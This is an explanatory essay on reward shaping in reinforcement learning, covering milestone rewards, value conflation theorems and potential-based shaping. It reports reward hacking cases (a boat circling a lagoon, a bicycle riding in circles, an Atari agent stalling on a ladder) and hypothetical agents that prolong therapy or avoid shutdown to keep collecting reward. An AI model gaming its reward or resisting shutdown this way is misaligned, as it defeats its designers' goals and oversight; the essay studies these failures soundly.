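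Designers accept these risks because a policy that ignores the purpose of its subtask is easy to reuse. A policy for "get a key" works the same way whatever the key is for. The hierarchy as a whole can still represent the purpose. In Dietterich's taxi example, the taxi takes two actions to fetch a passenger and eight to deliver them. Each action has a reward of $-1$, and a delivery adds 20. MAXQ computes the value of fetching the passenger, $-2$, separately from the value of what follows, $20 - 8 = 12$, and adds them to get 10. If deliveries were no longer rewarded, fetching would still be worth $-2$, but what follows would be worth $-8$. An ordinary value function holds only the total, so it can't show which part has changed.

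In a hierarchical agent, a subgoal can be terminal for one component without being terminal for the agent. If the higher-level policy has learned that keys are useless in some maze, it can stop running "get a key". But if the chest becomes useless while that subtask is already running, the subtask's policy will normally carry on until it has the key. MAXQ can also choose again at every step instead of waiting for a subtask to end, but the agent then has to learn values for many more states.

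### Limited agents can do better with a different goal

Premise 4 of the argument is only that the two kinds of agent earn about the same. This may understate the problem. Experiments on agents with limited memory, foresight or learning ability suggest that such agents can earn considerably more when they pursue something other than the designer's goal.

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) distinguish the designer's objective from the internal reward function, which the agent tries to maximize. In one experiment, the agent is a bird on a three-by-three grid, with walls dividing it into three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

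The bird can tell where it is and whether it is hungry, but it can see a worm only when they are on the same square. It plans as far ahead as necessary, using a model learned from experience. However, the model treats the bird's current observation as a complete description of the world, so it can't represent which corridors the bird has already checked.

Sorg and colleagues searched for the internal reward that led the bird to eat the most worms. They considered functions of the form

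$$R_I = \beta_E\,\phi_E + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

where $\phi_E$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action from the same square. The second term is close to 1 for an action the bird hasn't taken there for a long time, and 0 for one it took on the previous step. The best weights they found were $\beta_E = 0.147$ and $\beta_c = 0.989$. Eating a worm therefore added only 0.147, while taking an action for the first time in ten steps added 0.89.

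| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reward only for worms | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random movement | 0.0060 | about 1,200 |
| Best internal reward | 0.0745 | about 14,900 |
| Keeps track of corridors it has checked | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

The bird that tried only to eat worms ate almost none, far fewer than one that moved at random. The bird that mostly sought out neglected actions ate about 65% as many worms as an agent that could remember where it had looked. An observer might reasonably conclude that this bird cared about exploring and only slightly about worms, which would be about right given its reward function.

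Another of the experiments rewards something closer to a milestone, such as a key, than exploring is. An acrobot is a two-link arm that has to swing its tip above a line, and the designer wants it to take as few steps as possible. Sorg and colleagues trained a learner with a fairly crude representation of the arm's position and speed. The best internal reward they found was roughly the height of the tip minus 0.1 at every step, which rewards progress towards the line. With this reward, all but the crudest version of the learner took fewer steps over 50 episodes.

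That reward helps only because the learner's skill is limited. A goal that helps a weak agent succeed can make a strong one fail. Height runs from $-1$ to 1, and the episode ends when the tip crosses the line at 0.5. An agent skilled enough to keep the tip at 0.4 would collect 0.3 on every step indefinitely and never finish.

The researchers found these internal rewards by trying many reward functions and keeping the best. They did not train a single network on the designer's reward and find that it had developed other goals. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) comes a step closer to ordinary training, with a method that gradually improves the internal reward using the agent's own experience. However, the method still adjusts an explicit reward function that the designer has set aside for this purpose. The experiments give a reason why training might favour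 an agent with the wrong goal if such an agent is among the candidates, but they don't show whether a neural network would form such a goal without anyone arranging it.

### Couldn't the agent just plan?

A capable agent might not need stored values. If it has a model of the maze, meaning it can predict what its actions will do, it can think through a trip to the key and then to the chest. Once it finds that the chest is empty, it can conclude that the key is worth nothing, without opening ten empty chests first or changing any of its weights.

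This works if the plan extends all the way to the chest. But planning gets expensive quickly. With four possible moves at each step, there are $4^{10}$ ways to make ten moves, or about a million. In a small maze the agent can skip most of them, because many lead to the same square. In tasks where situations rarely repeat, it can't save nearly as much. A common solution is to plan for some number of steps $d$ and use a stored value for everything after that:

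$$\text{score} = \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \gamma^k r_k + \gamma^d V(s_d)$$

Suppose someone has emptied the chest. The agent's model reflects this, but its stored value for holding a key still dates from when chests were full. A planner that looks only four steps ahead gets as far as the key, so it scores the trip at $0.9^4 \times 0.53 \approx 0.35$ and fetches the key, even though its model has enough information to work out that the trip is pointless. A planner that looks ahead as far as the opened chest scores the same trip at 0.

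Sorg and colleagues measured how much planning can replace other goals. In this version of the worm experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead, and it had no stored values for anything beyond them. If the worm was too far away to appear in any plan, a bird rewarded only for worms had no reason to prefer one direction over another. The extra reward for neglected actions gave it one. This helped most at intermediate planning depths, where it was sometimes worth at least as much as two more steps of planning. The worm was never more than eight steps of planning away, so a bird that planned at least that far behaved optimally when rewarded only for worms, and no other reward could improve on it.

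So the objection is right about agents that can plan to the end of their task, but it is much weaker for agents that can't, which include almost any agent with a long task. A planner could also recompute its stored values whenever its model changes, but this takes computation too, and the planner has to detect that the change matters.

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that agents making complex plans will generally judge those plans by a learned value function and not by the reward function itself. He has in mind a future kind of AI that plans with a model and never stops learning, so the actual reward corrects its value function after it carries out a plan. He therefore thinks that a wrong value function causes lasting trouble only if the agent does something irreversible, such as editing its own reward function, or deliberately avoids the experience that would correct the error,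 as people avoid an addictive drug.

That seems too optimistic about how quickly correction works, at least for simple learners. The one-step learner needed seven trips before the value of the key began to fall. A better algorithm would need fewer, but several wasted trips could still matter if each one takes a lot of time or resources. And agents that developers train and then deploy with fixed weights get no such correction after deployment, though Byrnes contrasts these with the kind he expects.

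It also isn't always clear whether a particular network plans. A network trained without an explicit model of its environment can still learn to predict and compare possible routes internally, and an agent that appears to plan may only have learned many good responses. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, can check by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the agent's later route from the network's internal activity before the agent moves. If the probe succeeds, they can then alter that activity and see whether the agent takes a different route. This second step is needed because the network might contain information about the route without using it.

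Such an experiment could show that an agent plans, but not whether it treats keys as a means or an end, because a network with a high stored value for keys could also plan an excellent route to one. To find out, the researcher would have to empty the chest in full view of the agent and check whether the network's rating of the key changes *before* the agent has tried to open the chest. If the rating drops at once, the agent is probably working out the key's value from what the key can do. If it drops only after further training, the network was relying on a stored value.

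### What greater capability would change

More capable agents should benefit less from wanting a milestone for its own sake, because they can plan further ahead, remember more of what they have tried and represent their situation more accurately. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without any limits would gain nothing from an internal reward that differs from the designer's.

But whether an agent's foresight is too limited depends on its task, and people tend to give better agents harder tasks. An agent that can plan 50 steps ahead doesn't need stored values in the maze, but on a project that takes 5,000 steps, it would be about as short-sighted as the bird that could look only a step or two ahead. It would then rely on larger milestones, perhaps a working prototype or a bigger budget instead of a key.

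Greater capability also wouldn't remove a goal that the agent already has. If an agent wants open chests and uses the stored value of keys as a shortcut, better planning will make it rely on the shortcut less often and skip more of the useless keys. If it values keys for themselves, better planning will help it find more of them, including ones behind walls and locked doors that it couldn't reach before. An experimenter could distinguish the two cases by freezing the agent's weights, making the chests visibly empty, and varying how far ahead the agent plans. As it plans further, key-collecting should decline if it comes from the shortcut but continue if it comes from a terminal goal.

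## When does rewarding a milestone change what it is best to do?

An agent that plans perfectly will still collect useless keys if the reward for them is large enough. Better learning can correct errors that come from stored values and short foresight. But when the reward function gives too much reward for a means, pursuing that means is the best policy, and a better learner will find that policy sooner.

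### Agents that never finished

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for getting closer to the goal but, according to *reward shaping* (2021), a set of online study notes, did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles. Suppose each metre closer earns 0.01. A circle that takes the bicycle 10 metres closer and then 10 metres back earns 0.1. After a hundred circles, the agent has earned as much as it would by riding straight to a goal a kilometre away, and it can earn more by continuing to circle.

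*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces well-known bugs of this sort to shaping rewards that aren't potential-based. With such rewards, an agent that undoes its progress may not lose the reward it got for making it. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) mentions a similar case, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate.

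In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the course and get nothing directly for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) used this score to reward an agent, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. The milestone rewards in this case were the entire reward, rather than an addition to a correct one.

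Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto warned designers in their 1998 textbook that if subgoals earned reward, "the agent might find a way to achieve them without achieving the real goal". *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) quotes the passage.

A learned reward function kept an agent on a ladder in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a neural network called a reward model learned to predict the annotator's preferences by assigning a reward to every screen. The researchers then froze some finished reward models and trained new agents on them. In three games the new agents did much worse, and their game score collapsed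 while the predicted reward rose. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but Marklund and colleagues report that it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to imprecisely timed rewards, with the learned reward anticipating points that were still to come. The frozen models seem to come from runs with a simulated annotator, since the researchers picked the best of several runs and had only one run per game with human annotators. The simulated annotator judged clips by the points scored in them, so it never gave the ladder credit for what might happen later. But each label covered 25 steps and didn't show which step earned the points. This is the credit assignment problem again, this time in learning the reward function. As a result, a step that merely leads to points can apparently be rewarded even when the annotator judges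 only the points themselves.

### Mixing reward with value

One might hope that such errors do little harm. If the reward function pays for the steps that a person would take, the agent should at least follow the person's route. Marklund and colleagues show that this hope can fail badly, using a task that never ends. They rank policies by average reward per step:

$$\text{average}(\pi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r(S_1) + r(S_2) + \dots + r(S_n)\big]}{n}$$

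The true reward function $r$ expresses what people want for its own sake, and $r_*$ is the highest average that any policy can reach. Without an end or a discount, total reward can grow forever, so they measure the value of a state by how far ahead of the average the agent gets by starting there:

$$V_*(s) = \lim_{\gamma \to 1}\; \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r(S_t) \mid \pi_*,\, S_0 = s\big] - r_*\Big)$$

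where $\pi_*$ is the best policy. A proxy reward function $\hat r$, the one that the agent actually trains on, *conflates* reward and value if

$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some $c > 0$, some constant $k$ and some $\beta$ between 0 (exclusive) and 1. The constants are there because stretching or shifting every reward doesn't change which policies are better. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. At $\beta = 0.05$, the proxy is 95% reward and 5% value, and at $\beta = 1$ it pays for value alone.

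### A milestone worth 1% of the goal

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it reaches the milestone with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise stays there. The milestone has a reward of $-1$ per step, and the agent can stay at the milestone or move on to the goal. The goal has a reward of $M$, and the agent then returns to the common state.

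When $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the best policy always moves on. It needs 100 steps on average to leave the common state, then spends one step at the milestone and one at the goal. Those 102 steps earn a reward of $20 - 1 = 19$, an average of $19/102 \approx 0.19$ per step. The worst policy goes to the milestone and stays there, so it averages $-1$ per step.

Now suppose the designer replaces the milestone's $-1$ with a small positive reward $b$. Staying there earns $b$ on every step, while moving on earns $b + 20$ every 102 steps. Staying is better when

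$$b > \frac{b + 20}{102}, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad b > \frac{20}{101} \approx 0.198$$

A milestone reward of about 1% of the final reward is therefore enough to make the worst policy optimal. (If the designer leaves the $-1$ in place and adds a bonus on top, the bonus has to exceed 1.198.)

The change is also abrupt. At $b = 0.19$, the best policy for the proxy is still the right one, with a true average of 0.19. At $b = 0.20$, the best policy for the proxy is to stay at the milestone, which has a true average of $-1$. Its proxy score is 0.200, compared with 0.198 for the right policy, so someone who watched only the proxy score would see almost no difference between them.

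The value function makes this kind of error easy to commit, because it rates the milestone nearly as highly as the goal:

| State | True reward | Value, compared with the common state |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Milestone | −1 | 18.63 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.81 |

An agent at the milestone has finished the long wait and is one step from a reward of 20. With these numbers, mixing in about 6% of value raises the milestone above the threshold and changes the best policy, but mixing in 5% does not.

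Theorem 1 gives the general result for this example. For any minimum degree of conflation $\beta_* > 0$, however small, if $M is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, every policy that is optimal for the proxy has a true average of $-1$. Because $M$ and $\epsilon$ are chosen after $\beta_*$, the theorem shows that any slight mixture ruins some version of this task, but not that it ruins a given version. For large $M$ and small $\epsilon$, the mixture needed is roughly $\epsilon + 1/M$, or about 0.2% when the goal is worth 1,000 and the chance of leaving the common state is one in a thousand.

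Marklund and colleagues draw two conditions from the example. States with high reward must be hard to visit often, and there must be states with high value but reward well below average that the agent can visit as often as it chooses. The first condition makes a large difference. If the agent could always leave the common state in one step ($\epsilon = 1$), it would reach the goal every three steps, and staying at the milestone would be better only if the milestone reward exceeded 10, half the final reward.

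The paper's hypothetical case is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. A human therapist has the patient resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward function learned from therapists' transcripts might give reward for each short abstention, but a cured patient leaves, and the reward stops. The policy with the highest reward could then be to have the patient repeat short abstentions and never finish the treatment. The paper acknowledges that a sensible provider would notice and fix this, but the provider might then have to fix another milestone in the same way.

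### Rewards learned from people's choices

Designers who never reward a milestone themselves may end up with a reward function that rewards one. Suppose Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. An assistant that learns only from her choice can't tell whether to cook more vegetables or look for healthier ice cream.

Marklund and colleagues model this with a person who compares two short clips of behaviour, $h$ and $h'$. The person counts the reward in each clip and also the value of the state in which it ends:

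$$G(h) = r(s_0) + \dots + r(s_{T-1}) + V_*(s_T), \qquad P(h \text{ chosen}) = \sigma\big(G(h) - G(h')\big)$$

Here $s_0, \dots, s_T$ are the states in clip $h$, and $G(h')$ is the same total for the other clip.

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. Standard reward learning assumes that people judge clips only by the reward inside them, so it attributes every choice to that reward.

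Theorem 2 covers single-step clips, where both clips in a pair start in the same state. The starting state contributes equally to both, so the choice depends only on the difference in value between the two states that the agent reaches. The learner treats this difference as a difference in reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, which is complete conflation ($\beta = 1$).

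Theorem 3 applies that learned reward to the three-state example. The agent now trains on the right-hand column of the table above, so it earns 18.63 per step by staying at the milestone and averages about 0.38 by moving on. The harm no longer depends on a very large goal or a very long wait. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the true average reward is $-1$ for any $M$ above about 1.01. Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the learned function becomes some blend of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe misalignment with longer clips too, but Theorem 3 doesn't cover them.

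Real annotators seem to reward means to a goal. Ibarz and colleagues told their human annotators to judge only the outcome visible in a clip, but in Pong and Breakout the annotators favoured hitting the ball over scoring points. The agent could therefore sometimes gain reward by dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. Annotators also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, and this preference trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Yet in Beamrider, human feedback worked better than simulated feedback, and the researchers think implicit shaping was probably the reason. Neither result is very firm, because there was only one human-labelled run per game.

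### When learned rewards don't cause loops

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, start from a similar mistake and reach a milder conclusion. In their model, people prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions fall less short of the best available. Standard reward learning then recovers an approximation of the optimal advantage function:

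$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the return expected after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The advantage is 0 for the best action in any state and negative for every other action. If the agent receives exactly this function as its reward, the best policies don't change, and learning gets easier because each reward shows whether the action was right. In the three-state example, moving on from the milestone would earn 0 and staying would earn about −1.19 per step.

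Despite these different outcomes, the two models of human choice give the same choice probabilities when two clips start in the same state and actions have predictable results. An important difference is that Marklund and colleagues let the learned reward depend only on the state, so that reward must be the same whether the agent passes through the milestone or stays there. An advantage function can assign the two different values. The Atari reward models took the last few frames as input but not the agent's action, which may have made waiting on a ladder harder to penalize.

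A learned advantage function also contains errors, and Knox and colleagues found that these can reintroduce the loops. Suppose an agent can walk round four squares back to where it started, and the errors add up to $+0.01$ over the circuit. Without discounting, it can earn unlimited reward by never finishing. If every circuit has a negative total, the agent will always finish, even in tasks where it shouldn't. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, the researchers compared the results of using the learned function as a reward and of taking the action it rates highest. Performance differed in 75 runs, and 73 of those fit their hypothesis about the highest circuit total.

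The harm was therefore real but uncommon. Marklund and colleagues cite this work as finding that such agents do poorly, which seems harsher than the paper's own conclusion that the mistake is "not ruinous" on average. But all the preferences in these experiments came from the regret model, so the results can't show how often human choices would produce such errors. The paper also warns that an arbitrary bias for or against finishing is common.

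They point out that the chat models of the time avoided this problem because developers treated each reply as a complete task. Training favoured the reply with the highest score, and rewards never accumulated round a loop. A developer who summed the same learned reward over a long task would lose that protection.

### How far the theorem reaches

Marklund and colleagues prove Theorem 1 only for their three-state task and leave a more general version to future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards, which won't be an exact blend of reward and value. The theorem is about optimal policies, and a real learner may never find the loop.

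The result also depends on using long-run averages. An agent that discounts later rewards gains less from collecting a small one forever, so the milestone reward must be larger to make staying optimal. In the worked example, it would have to exceed about 0.39 with $\gamma = 0.99$, and about 2.2, or 11% of the final reward, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

Rewarding each milestone only once removes the loop, but in a task that repeats, the reward has to become available again at some point. CyclER, the method in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024), rewards each step of progress at most once per visit to the goal state. Under this rule, an agent in the three-state example would collect $b$ on reaching the milestone and then lose 1 for every further step it waited there, so moving on would be best however large $b$ was. Likewise, the boat would have gained nothing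 by hitting the same targets in the lagoon again if each target had given a reward only once per lap of the course.

A reward given only once can still change the best policy by making a detour worthwhile. In the earlier maze, fetching a spare key two steps away cut the agent's return from 0.53 to 0.35. If the agent receives 0.2 the first time it picks up each key, the spare key adds $0.2 \times 0.9^2 \approx 0.16$, not quite enough to make up the loss. At 0.23 per key, fetching the spare key becomes optimal.

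Designers can also keep the milestone rewards small. *ELLA* (2021) describes a method that rewards an agent for completing simple instructions within a larger task, and keeps that reward low enough that every failed attempt earns less than an optimal one. The designer needs some knowledge of how many rewards a failing agent could collect. In the one-chest maze, the best return is 0.35. If an agent could complete 20 rewarded subtasks without opening the chest, the reward for each would have to be less than about 0.017. Such small rewards may do little to speed up learning, though the designer can scale up all the rewards by the same factor.

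### Does the agent want the milestone?

The bicycle, the boat and the ladder are all cases of reward misspecification. Each agent collected a lot of the reward it trained on, but it could have done so whether it wanted the milestone, wanted reward, or acted from habit. We can't distinguish these possibilities from the theorems either, because the theorems only cover which policy is optimal for a given reward function, and many different networks could carry out that policy.

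The title *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* can obscure this distinction because the "ends" it refers to are those encoded in the reward function. In one of the paper's examples, people want an agent to shut itself down, and the learned reward function rewards steps toward shutdown. The agent may then get the most reward by taking such steps forever and never shutting down. Marklund and colleagues describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. But the agent stays on to keep collecting reward, so staying on is a means, and the agent would have no reason to do it if the reward stopped.

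A devaluation test would require removing the reward for the milestone, and Ibarz and colleagues came close to this when they let annotators keep labelling clips during training. Agents still exploited errors in the reward model at times, and their game scores dropped for a while. But once the bad behaviour was common enough to appear in the clips, new labels could lower its reward, and the researchers found persistent exploitation only with frozen reward models. So whatever the agents had learned to pursue, they stopped pursuing it soon after the reward for it was gone. However, their weights were still changing, so they may have had the milestone as a terminal goal until further training removed it.

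## What does potential-based shaping guarantee, and what does it leave open?

The bicycle agent would have gained nothing by riding in circles if every metre in the wrong direction had cost as much as a metre in the right direction earned. Ng and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. The designer gives each state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the discounted change in that score to the task's own reward:

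$$F(s, a, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The same policies are optimal with and without the added reward, whether the score is the distance to the goal, the number of keys the agent holds, or a bad guess at the state's value.

The proof adds up the extra reward along a path. Over three steps it comes to

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

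The potential of each intermediate state is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels. After $N$ steps, only $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. That leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. Near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, according to a lecture on the 1999 paper.

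Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other form of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. No other form is safe in *all* environments, but many are safe in some, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, correcting the view people sometimes take that every other milestone reward does harm. In the maze with a spare key two steps off the path, a one-off bonus of 0.2 per key left the right policy optimal, but a bonus of 0.23 did not. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. But a designer who trains an agent in some mazes and uses it in others may not know the task in advance, and a guarantee that holds for any maze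 is most useful in that case.

### Ten keys and three chests

Suppose the potential is the number of keys the agent holds, with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$) and a potential of 0 once the episode is over. The shaping then adds 1 each time the agent picks up a key. Opening a chest uses up a key, so the shaping subtracts 1 from the chest's reward. When the episode ends, the agent loses 1 for each key it still has. An agent that collects ten keys and opens three chests gets $10 - 3 - 7 = 0$ from the shaping. A plain bonus of 0.5 per key would add 5, even though it gives only half as much for each pickup.

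| Episode | Chest reward alone | With a plain bonus of 0.5 per key | With potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 keys, 2 chests | 2 | 7 | 2 |

Under the plain bonus, an agent earns more reward by collecting all ten keys and running out of time before opening the last chest than by opening all three chests with three keys. Potential-based shaping doesn't create that incentive.

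With discounting, potential-based shaping takes back part of the reward gradually. Suppose each key has a potential of 0.2 and $\gamma = 0.9$. Picking up a key earns $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, and each later step holding it loses 0.02, because $0.9 \times 0.2 - 0.2 = -0.02$. If the agent kept the key forever, the discounted penalties would exactly cancel the initial reward. If the designer leaves out the discount, so that the agent gets 0.2 for picking up the key and loses 0.2 at the chest, an agent that values later rewards less gains by picking keys up early and using them late.

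Ng and colleagues tried a potential based on milestones themselves. Their agent had to cross a grid and pick up four numbered flags in order before reaching the goal. The potential was a rough estimate of the steps remaining, with a minus sign:

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

Here $n$ is the number of flags the agent has, and $t$ is the number of steps it would need to go straight to the goal. If $t$ is 40, the potential starts at $-36$ and rises by 8 with each flag. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a simpler potential that rises by a fixed amount with each subgoal achieved.

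### What happens when an episode ends

The example depended on the agent losing the potential from its seven leftover keys at the end. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that without that rule, an episode that stops after $N$ steps leaves a term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ that hasn't shrunk to zero and depends on where the agent chose to finish.

In Grześ's example, an episode can end with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, or with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped reward is $1000\gamma$ for the first ending and $100 + 10\gamma$ for the second. The agent should choose the second, but the first has the higher shaped reward for any $\gamma$ above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but the same problem can then occur one step earlier, because the states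 just before the two endings can also have different potentials. His solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when time runs out.

This is easy to get wrong with keys. If the program cuts off the episode without making the final deduction, an agent with ten keys gets 10 in total whether there are three chests or two. Opening a chest adds 1 and subtracts 1, so the agent has no reason to open any. The shaping was meant to be harmless guidance, but the agent is now rewarded for the total number of keys and opened chests it finishes with.

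### Shaping as a set of starting values

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains how shaping can still help an agent learn even though it adds the same constant to every policy's return. The explanation applies to agents that keep a table of estimates $Q(s, a)$ of the return expected after each action in each state. Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives none, but its initial estimates are higher by $\Phi(s)$ in each state. If both have the same experiences, their estimates change by the same amounts at every step.

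On the first update, the shaped learner's temporal-difference error includes $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ as a reward. The unshaped learner's error includes the same two terms because they are already in its estimates for $s'$ and $s$. Both tables therefore change equally, so the next errors match as well, and so on through training. The tables always differ by $\Phi(s)$, but this difference is the same for every action in a state, so any learner that chooses by comparing actions will behave identically in both cases. Wiewiora notes that nearly all the usual ways of choosing actions rely on such comparisons.

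For a learner like this, potential-based shaping with 0.5 per key is equivalent to starting with an estimate that holding a key is worth 0.5. If the key leads to no reward, experience lowers that estimate, just as it lowered the value of the emptied chest. A plain bonus, by contrast, keeps rewarding the learner for keys as long as it stays in place.

In REINFORCE, which updates the policy according to the return that follows each action, the hint largely disappears. If the potential is zero at the end, the shaped return from step $t$ is the original return minus the potential of the current state, $Z_t - \Phi(S_t)$. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the action taken in that state, so on average it doesn't change the update. A plain bonus for picking up keys reinforced that behavior even in episodes where the untrained maze agent never opened a chest. With potential-based shaping, the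 agent loses the bonus again by the end of such an episode, so the return from the pickup onward, including the bonus, is 0 and the pickup gets no reinforcement. A milestone reward of this kind seems to help mainly when the learner updates on the bonus before accounting for the later deduction, as temporal-difference learners do.

A good potential can help the agent a great deal, while a bad one wastes effort. If the designer could set $\Phi$ to the optimal value function, every state would have an optimal value of 0 in the shaped task, and each reward would immediately show whether the last step was a good one. *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022) compared potentials in PinBall, where the agent steers a ball to a goal. A potential based on distance to the goal sped up learning when multiplied by 100, but had no significant effect at its original scale. Random potentials made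 learning worse.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that adding the same number to every potential changes how well deep networks learn, though in the idealized theory it should have no effect. Wiewiora's result applies to learners that store their estimates in a table, where changing one estimate leaves the others unchanged. In a neural network, an update for one state also changes the output for others, so two reward functions with the same best policies can produce quite different networks.

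### The value function as potential and as reward

Marklund and colleagues' three-state task shows why it matters to reward changes in a score instead of the score itself. Using the optimal value function as the reward made the worst policy optimal, but using the same function as a potential does not change which policy is optimal.

| What the agent does | True reward | Value used as the reward | True reward plus the change in value |
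|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the milestone | −1 | 18.63 | −1 |
| Moves from milestone to goal | −1 | 18.63 | 0.19 |
| Returns from goal to common state | 20 | 19.81 | 0.19 |

In the last column, an agent that waits at the milestone gets only its true reward of $-1$, because the value of its state doesn't change. Moving on to the goal raises the value by about 1.19, and leaving the goal lowers it by 19.81. This task never ends and has no discount, but the argument still holds because the value can't rise forever, so its changes average to zero over a long run. The right policy averages 0.19 per step and waiting averages $-1$, both the same as without shaping.

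The last column differs from the optimal advantage function only by the constant 0.19, and that function is safe as a reward if the agent receives it exactly. So a designer with a good estimate of how promising each state is can safely reward the agent for reaching a more promising state, provided the agent loses as much when it goes back. Marklund and colleagues warn against rewarding the agent for *being* in a promising state.

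Designers often don't make this distinction. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox describes a review of 19 papers on training self-driving cars. Thirteen used reward shaping, and he and his co-authors examined eight of those closely. None of the eight used a recognized safe method or explicitly separated the shaping rewards from the true reward, and only two acknowledged that they were shaping. Language models now write reward functions too. The reward functions in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) leave out the discount correction and may include penalties for stagnation. The paper doesn't claim that these rewards preserve the best policy, and it warns that even a one-time milestone bonus can change which paths the agent prefers.

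### Extensions of the guarantee

The original theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state and stays fixed during training. Much of the later work is an attempt to relax these conditions.

Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential can change during training, as long as each step evaluates the state the agent leaves using the potential at the time it leaves, and the state it enters using the potential at the time it arrives. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential throughout training, with guidance from a model that can interpret images.

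Bahrpeyma describes two ways a designer could lose the guarantee. The first involves algorithms that store past steps and learn from them again later, as many do. If the program recomputes a stored reward using a newer potential for the state the agent entered but the old one for the state it left, the terms no longer cancel. The second is when the potential depends on the learner itself, for instance on its current value estimates. The theorem then applies to a larger process that includes the learner's internal state, and Bahrpeyma warns against claiming that it preserves the best policies of the original task.

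Intrinsic motivation rewards an agent for exploring or for encountering something new. Such a bonus usually depends on what the agent has already seen, so it doesn't fit the original form of potential-based shaping. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes et al., 2024) introduces PBIM, a method that converts these bonuses into potential-based ones. The agent receives them as usual during the episode and loses their total, adjusted for discounting, on the last step. A generalization called GRM lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus, as long as it is no earlier than the agent receives the bonus and no later than the end of the episode.

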